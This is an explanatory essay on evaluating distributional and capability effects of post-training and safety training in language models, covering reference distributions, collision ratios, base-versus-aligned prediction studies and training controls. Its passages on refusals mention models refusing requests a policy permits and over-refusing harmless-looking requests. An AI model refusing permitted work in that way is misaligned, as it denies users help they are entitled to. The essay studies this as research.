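| Restored layers | Anyone with both sets of weights | A search for the right layers, once |
| Retraining | Anyone who can train the model | Data and computation, once |

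The cheapest test for an evaluator can become the most expensive remedy when it has to be applied to every request. Suppose a prompt that restores variety adds one cent to each request, while retraining would cost $1,000. After 100,000 requests, users have paid as much for the prompt as the developer would have paid for retraining, and after ten million they have paid a hundred times as much. People who use a model through a company's website usually can't retrain it or restore its layers, and if they don't know which prompt to use, they get the lighthouse story every time.

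Despite this objection, the effort needed to recover an ability is still a reasonable measure of what training did to the model, but an evaluator should report the effort for an ordinary user separately from the effort for the developer. When recovery is easy for the developer, it may be better for the developer to do it once, by retraining the model or building the random choice into the product, than to leave every user to find a workaround.

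## Choosing the reference distribution

An evaluator who measures how hard it is to restore an ability assumes that the model should behave as it did before safety training. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but developers may have changed which pronoun the model produces after "The nurse said that" because they disliked the old behaviour. To call such a change a loss or a gain, an evaluator has to choose a reference distribution to judge the model's outputs against.

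### One change, judged three ways

Suppose 87% of nurses are women, and a base model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 95% of the time and "he" otherwise. Suppose post-training then lowers the share of "she" to 70%. The table gives KL(reference‖model), the model's extra log loss on text drawn from the reference.

| Reference | Share of "she" | Distance before (nats) | Distance after (nats) |
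|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Nursing workforce | 87% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The change is a loss relative to the base model but a large gain relative to an even split, because the distance from an even split falls by almost nine-tenths. The model ends up slightly worse relative to the workforce, because training overshot the workforce share. Any share between about 75% and 95% would have been closer to the workforce share than the base model's was.

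### The base model and its filtered version

The base model is a convenient reference because nobody has to collect data or agree on values. It works best on harmless prompts where nobody wanted the outputs to change, such as a request to suggest a name for a cat. It works badly where the base model was wrong, because an improvement then adds to the distance from the base model just as damage does.

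Base models can fail to follow even simple instructions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, one task was to choose among five options with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The three base models missed this target by a total variation distance of 0.30 to 0.36. Their instruction-tuned versions did worse, at 0.45 to 0.50, but a model that matched its base perfectly would still have failed the task.

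The filtered base distribution removes forbidden replies and preserves the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. It suits rules that clearly separate permitted replies from forbidden ones, such as the proof checks that Kruszewski and colleagues use. It also requires those relative probabilities to be sensible.

The filtered distribution may be a poor reference. Suppose someone describes chest pain to a base model, and 98% of its replies are diagnoses that the rule forbids, 1.9% are jokes, and 0.1% advise calling an ambulance. Removing the diagnoses leaves 95% jokes and 5% good advice, so a model that always recommended an ambulance would count as badly distorted. In the nurse example, filtering changes nothing, because the rule forbids neither pronoun.

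### A human population

When a model stands in for people, as in a trial run of a survey, the natural reference is a human population, and the evaluator has to specify which one. A base model learns from what people write, and the share of "she" in writing about nurses may differ from the share of women among nurses.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics from a 2019 American survey. In one test, each model played individual respondents, answering in its own words, and an AI judge matched the replies to the survey's options. In the other, each model estimated the share of people choosing each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, over the whole sample and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

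| | Answering as respondents | Estimating the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at answering as respondents, and the larger post-trained models were better at estimating. So even with the reference fixed, whether post-training caused a loss depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's distribution. However, the base models beat a uniform distribution, which would score 0.271, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale, they beat it in 20 of 21.

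Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that the base models shrank differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them, which suggests that the post-trained models were imitating stereotypes. A model could match the population as a whole and still misrepresent every group in it.

Other tests favour post-trained models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models a respondent's earlier answers and had them predict the next one. Instruction-tuned versions tended to be more accurate than base versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world distributions, and instruction-tuned models did as well as their base models or better in every model family. But predicting one person's answer from a long record and knowing a population's statistics are different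 tasks from producing a varied set of respondents.

When no human data exist, using a capable model's answers instead is risky, because a stable answer from one model is little evidence of what people prefer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models estimate travellers' preferences among 300 American airports, as well as preferences for restaurants and products. Each model gave stable favourites when asked repeatedly, but answers differed between models. Among Llama models of different sizes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between airport preferences was 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the traveller or setting described in the prompt moved a model's answers by only 0.13 to 0.33.

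Training a model to match human data may make it worse at other tasks. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the distribution of people's answers to political survey questions. The trained model's average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.13 on new questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. But when Jo trained the model to match the answers that panels of 100 people gave on the game show *Family Feud*, it lost creative ability even though it matched the panels better, so a comparison with the panels' answers alone would have missed the loss.

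A human population is a poor reference on questions that people often get wrong. A medical assistant, for example, should not repeat a misconception as often as the public does.

### Describing people and following norms

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well models predict what people do, rather than what people think they should do. It compares 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, which it calls aligned models, on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games.

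| Game | The person's decision | Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a division of money that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
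| Repeated matrix games | Whether to cooperate, or which of two options to coordinate on | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

For each decision, the prompt contained the rules and the game so far. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities the model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", rescaled them to sum to one, and correlated them with what people had chosen. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers left out a pair for a given game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This removed about half of the comparisons, but base models also won most of them under every other cut-off the researchers tried.

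The prompt format could have produced this result, because post-trained models are tuned on chats and base models are trained on plain text. The main comparison therefore used each model's usual format. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both kinds of model got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat format.

Shapira and colleagues also changed the wording, for example by telling models to predict what a human would do or to act as a selfish or emotional player. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models predicted people better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The researchers could not compare results for four other wordings, mostly because the base models no longer gave enough probability to valid decisions. The base models' advantage therefore held only when the prompt ended in a structured form that they could complete.

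The result reversed in tests with no history of play. One used 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and another used 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The table also separates first rounds from later rounds for three of the repeated games.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
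| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing descriptive accounts of behaviour (how people act) from normative ones (how people should act). Raters reward fair and cooperative replies, so post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people endorse. This helps when people follow the norm, as they more often do in a simple one-off choice. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them, and base models predict this behaviour better.

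Their evidence for the norm comes from comparisons with Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. On average, the aligned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28. But an equilibrium is a norm of rational play, which can conflict with what raters approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the players betray each other in equilibrium, but raters would probably prefer them to cooperate. The correlations therefore show a shift towards textbook answers, but not that raters' approval caused it.

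Shapira and colleagues argue that the aligned models kept the relevant knowledge, since general damage would have hurt them in the one-shot games too. That rules out uniform damage, but the models might still have lost some skill at using a history of play. Asking them to predict what a human would do didn't restore it (base models won those comparisons 105 to 3), but further training or a different prompt might.

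The 235 comparisons are also not independent, because Qwen models account for 97 of them, but base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families. The people were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have faced unusual opponents. The comparison covers all of post-training and doesn't isolate safety training.

These results show a capability loss if the model is meant to simulate customers who haggle, but someone building an assistant that gives fair advice on haggling might not want it to retaliate as people do.

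### Too much variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, uses a collision ratio to measure whether a model's outputs are too varied or too uniform for its reference. A collision occurs when two independent replies to the same prompt are identical, and its probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of the replies:

R = Σ p(y)² / Σ r(y)²

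Here p is the model and r is the reference. The model repeats itself more than the reference does if the ratio is above 1, and is too varied if it is below 1. In the nurse example, two replies from the trained model match 58% of the time, compared with 77% for the workforce and 50% for an even split. The trained model is therefore too varied if the reference is the workforce (R = 0.75) and too uniform if it is an even split (R = 1.16).

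The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys. Three of the models repeated themselves too much, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, while the fourth started near 1. For Python programs, the researchers used average similarity instead of exact matches, and the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

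A small amount of fine-tuning on human answers could make the ratio worse. The model that started near 1 reached 2.22 on one survey before recovering. After about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 87% of nurses were men and a model said "she" 87% of the time, the ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence between the workforce and the model would be 1.41 nats. The paper proves that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(r‖p), so a model close to the reference must have similar variety.

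### Distributions fixed by the task

Some tasks specify the reference distribution. If a model simulates rolls of a fair die, each number should come up one time in six, whatever base models or people tend to say. This is the clearest kind of reference, but few tasks specify one.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to problems with several correct solutions. It proposes that a model should give every correct solution the same probability and wrong solutions none.

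They also explain how chance can make ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards collapse onto one correct solution, even when two start out equally likely. Suppose one of them happens to appear more often among the sampled attempts. Training strengthens it more, so it appears more often in the next round too. A solution whose probability falls to 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts, so training rarely strengthens it again.

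One argument for equal weights is that they are more robust if a solution later becomes unacceptable. Suppose a model gives four correct solutions probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the most common one is then ruled out. Only 30% of the model's outputs would still be acceptable. With equal weights, 75% would be, whichever solution was ruled out. Lochab and colleagues prove that equal weights give the best worst-case result.

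Their other argument adds a bonus of τ times the entropy to the reward. They state that equal weights on correct solutions are the unique optimum when τ is small enough, but strictly this holds only in the limit as τ approaches zero. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the optimum gives each wrong answer exp(−1/τ) times the probability of each right one. At τ = 0.1, that ratio is about 0.005%, but with ten right answers and a million wrong ones, the wrong ones together get 82% of the probability.

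Lochab and colleagues' training method avoids this problem by encouraging equal weights only among correct solutions. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it improved success over repeated attempts and kept single-attempt accuracy competitive. On one mathematics competition, pass@64 rose by up to 10 percentage points.

The effect of weighting solutions equally also depends on how we count them. A correct proof stays correct with an irrelevant sentence added, and there are far more padded proofs than concise ones. A model that gave every correct proof the same probability would therefore mostly write padded ones. In their analysis of collapse, Lochab and colleagues count solutions with the same underlying strategy as one, but this still requires deciding when two strategies are the same.

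On many tasks, people want the answers to be alike. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) divides requests into eight types according to which differences a user would find meaningful. The table gives an example of each type. Its last column, which is not part of the paper's scheme, suggests a reference distribution.

| Request | Meaningful differences | Possible reference |
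|---|---|---|
| Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None | The one right answer |
| Name a Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers | Equal weight on each country |
| Roll an imaginary die | Different random results | One-sixth for each face |
| Count the divisors of 196 | Different methods with the same answer | Equal weight on each method |
| Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions | Filtered base distribution |
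| Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives | A norm for accuracy and coverage |
| Tell a riddle | Different creative elements | Riddles by human writers |
| Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Different views | Suggestions from many people |

To check the scheme, 22 people judged 105 pairs of replies. Half the people looked for any meaningful difference, and the rest looked for the kind the scheme specifies for that type of request. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely. AI judges that followed the scheme had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the group that looked for any meaningful difference, compared with 0.78 for an embedding measure and 0.63 for variety of vocabulary. The study used only 15 pairs per type, and it left out the type that includes the divisor problem because the annotators lacked the mathematical training to judge it.

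The wrong kind of variety can also do harm. Jain and colleagues warn that a model made to vary its answers to questions like the one about Newton could misrepresent history.

### An endorsed norm

For some outputs, people write down a norm for what the model should do, because they don't want it to match the habits of either the base model or the public. An even split between "she" and "he" is one such norm, and a company's policy on dangerous requests is another. A norm is the most direct reference for safety training because it describes what the developers were aiming for.

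The norm for judging a model's outputs can change while the model stays the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI revised its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that came too close to asking for advice or instructions. Under the new one, the response depends on whether it would make harm materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not detailed guidance. A model that refuses to give the overview therefore complies with the old policy but withholds an answer that the new one permits.

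Policies also don't specify how often a model should give each permitted response. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows either an overview or a polite redirection in some cases. To calculate a distance, an evaluator has to take the proportions from another reference, such as the filtered base distribution.

A norm also needs careful wording. An even split between "he" and "she" is sensible after "The nurse said that", but not after "The nurse straightened his tie and said that", where "his" suggests the nurse is a man. A model that continued the second sentence with "she" half the time would satisfy a carelessly worded norm but would have become worse at using context. People may also disagree about the norm, so an evaluator should say who endorsed it. If the norm is the developer's own policy, the score shows only how well the model follows that policy.

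### Finding the cause with a control

A reference can show whether a change was an improvement, but not which part of training caused it. Identifying the cause requires a control, which is the same model with the same training except for the safety component. Suppose the developers of the nurse model also train a control, and it says "she" 88% of the time.

| Distance from reference (nats) | Base model (95% "she") | Control (88%) | With safety component (70%) |
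|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Nursing workforce | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Even split | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

If we compare only the base and finished models, safety training seems to have moved the model slightly further from the workforce, from 0.05 to 0.08. The control shows that the rest of post-training had brought the model almost exactly into line with the workforce, and the safety component then moved it away again. When the reference is an even split, the control shows that more than half of the improvement came from the rest of post-training.

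Published checkpoints from each stage of training can't replace a control. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes its checkpoint comparisons as observational because they don't isolate the effect of one training objective. Karouzos and colleagues found that two lines of Olmo 3 lost most of their variety at different stages, so an evaluator can't use their results to attribute the loss to one particular stage.

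*Tulu 3* (2024) ran one of the most direct controls, repeating supervised fine-tuning without the safety examples. Safety scores changed, but most skills stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that the safety examples did little harm to the skills tested at that stage. The comparison doesn't cover later preference training, and average test scores can miss a loss of variety.

A control model trained without the safety examples also gets less training, so researchers sometimes replace those examples with other data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), one copy of a model was trained on 500 million tokens of safety text and another on the same amount of web text. Both then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training, repeated with three random seeds. In one check, the two versions refused almost the same share of harmless requests that look harmful (37.7% and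 37.8%). But later preference training weakened refusal of harmful requests less in the version trained on safety text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) also gave identical later training to models with and without an extra safety stage, and general capability remained competitive.

A control can also test whether extra training of any kind would have had the same effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compares a Qwen2.5 base model with two models trained further from it. Average distance from five target distributions was 0.20 for the base model, 0.17 for a version trained on trillions more tokens without instruction training, and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. More training alone didn't make sampling worse. This comparison isolates the effect of instruction training as a whole, of which safety examples may be a small part.

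Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to refuse unsafe requests and another to give as much help as the policy allows, keeping the rest of the training the same. During reinforcement learning, the second model's reward was the reply's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. The second model was more helpful than the first, safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest.

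Without a model trained only for helpfulness, the experiment can't show how much either kind of safety training reduced helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over safe replies. If the two models gave safe replies to different requests, the difference between their averages partly reflects the difference in requests. The pass@k comparisons of base and trained models also lack a model trained only for helpfulness, which limits what they can show.

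Few outsiders can afford to train a control, so it helps when developers publish one. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered model along with the filtered ones, as well as versions of the unfiltered model with safeguards added after pretraining. Other researchers can use these to test abilities the original study left out.

### A procedure for evaluators

Before measuring anything, an evaluator should write down five things. For the nurse example, they might be:

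1. **The task.** The model continues sentences about an unnamed nurse in a tool for writing training materials.
2. **The permitted outputs.** It may use either pronoun unless the context settles which one is right.
3. **The reference.** Each pronoun should appear half the time in ambiguous sentences.
4. **Who endorses the reference.** The tool's publisher chose an even split after consulting nurses, and a researcher who wants to predict ordinary writing would choose differently.
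5. **The control.** A second copy of the model goes through the same post-training, with ordinary examples in place of those about gender stereotypes.

If people disagree about the reference, the evaluator can report the distance from each candidate. An evaluator who chose one after seeing the results could easily present almost any change as a gain.

The evaluator should then report the change on harmless prompts separately from the change on prompts that the training was meant to affect. Yuan and colleagues similarly separate benign, ambiguous and malicious requests. For the nurse model, the harmless prompts would include sentences that make the pronoun clear, such as the one about the tie, and sentences unrelated to nurses. If the control continues the sentence about the tie with "he" 98% of the time and the finished model does so only 80%, the safety component has probably made the model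 worse at using context, which is a capability loss whichever reference the evaluator chose for the ambiguous sentences.
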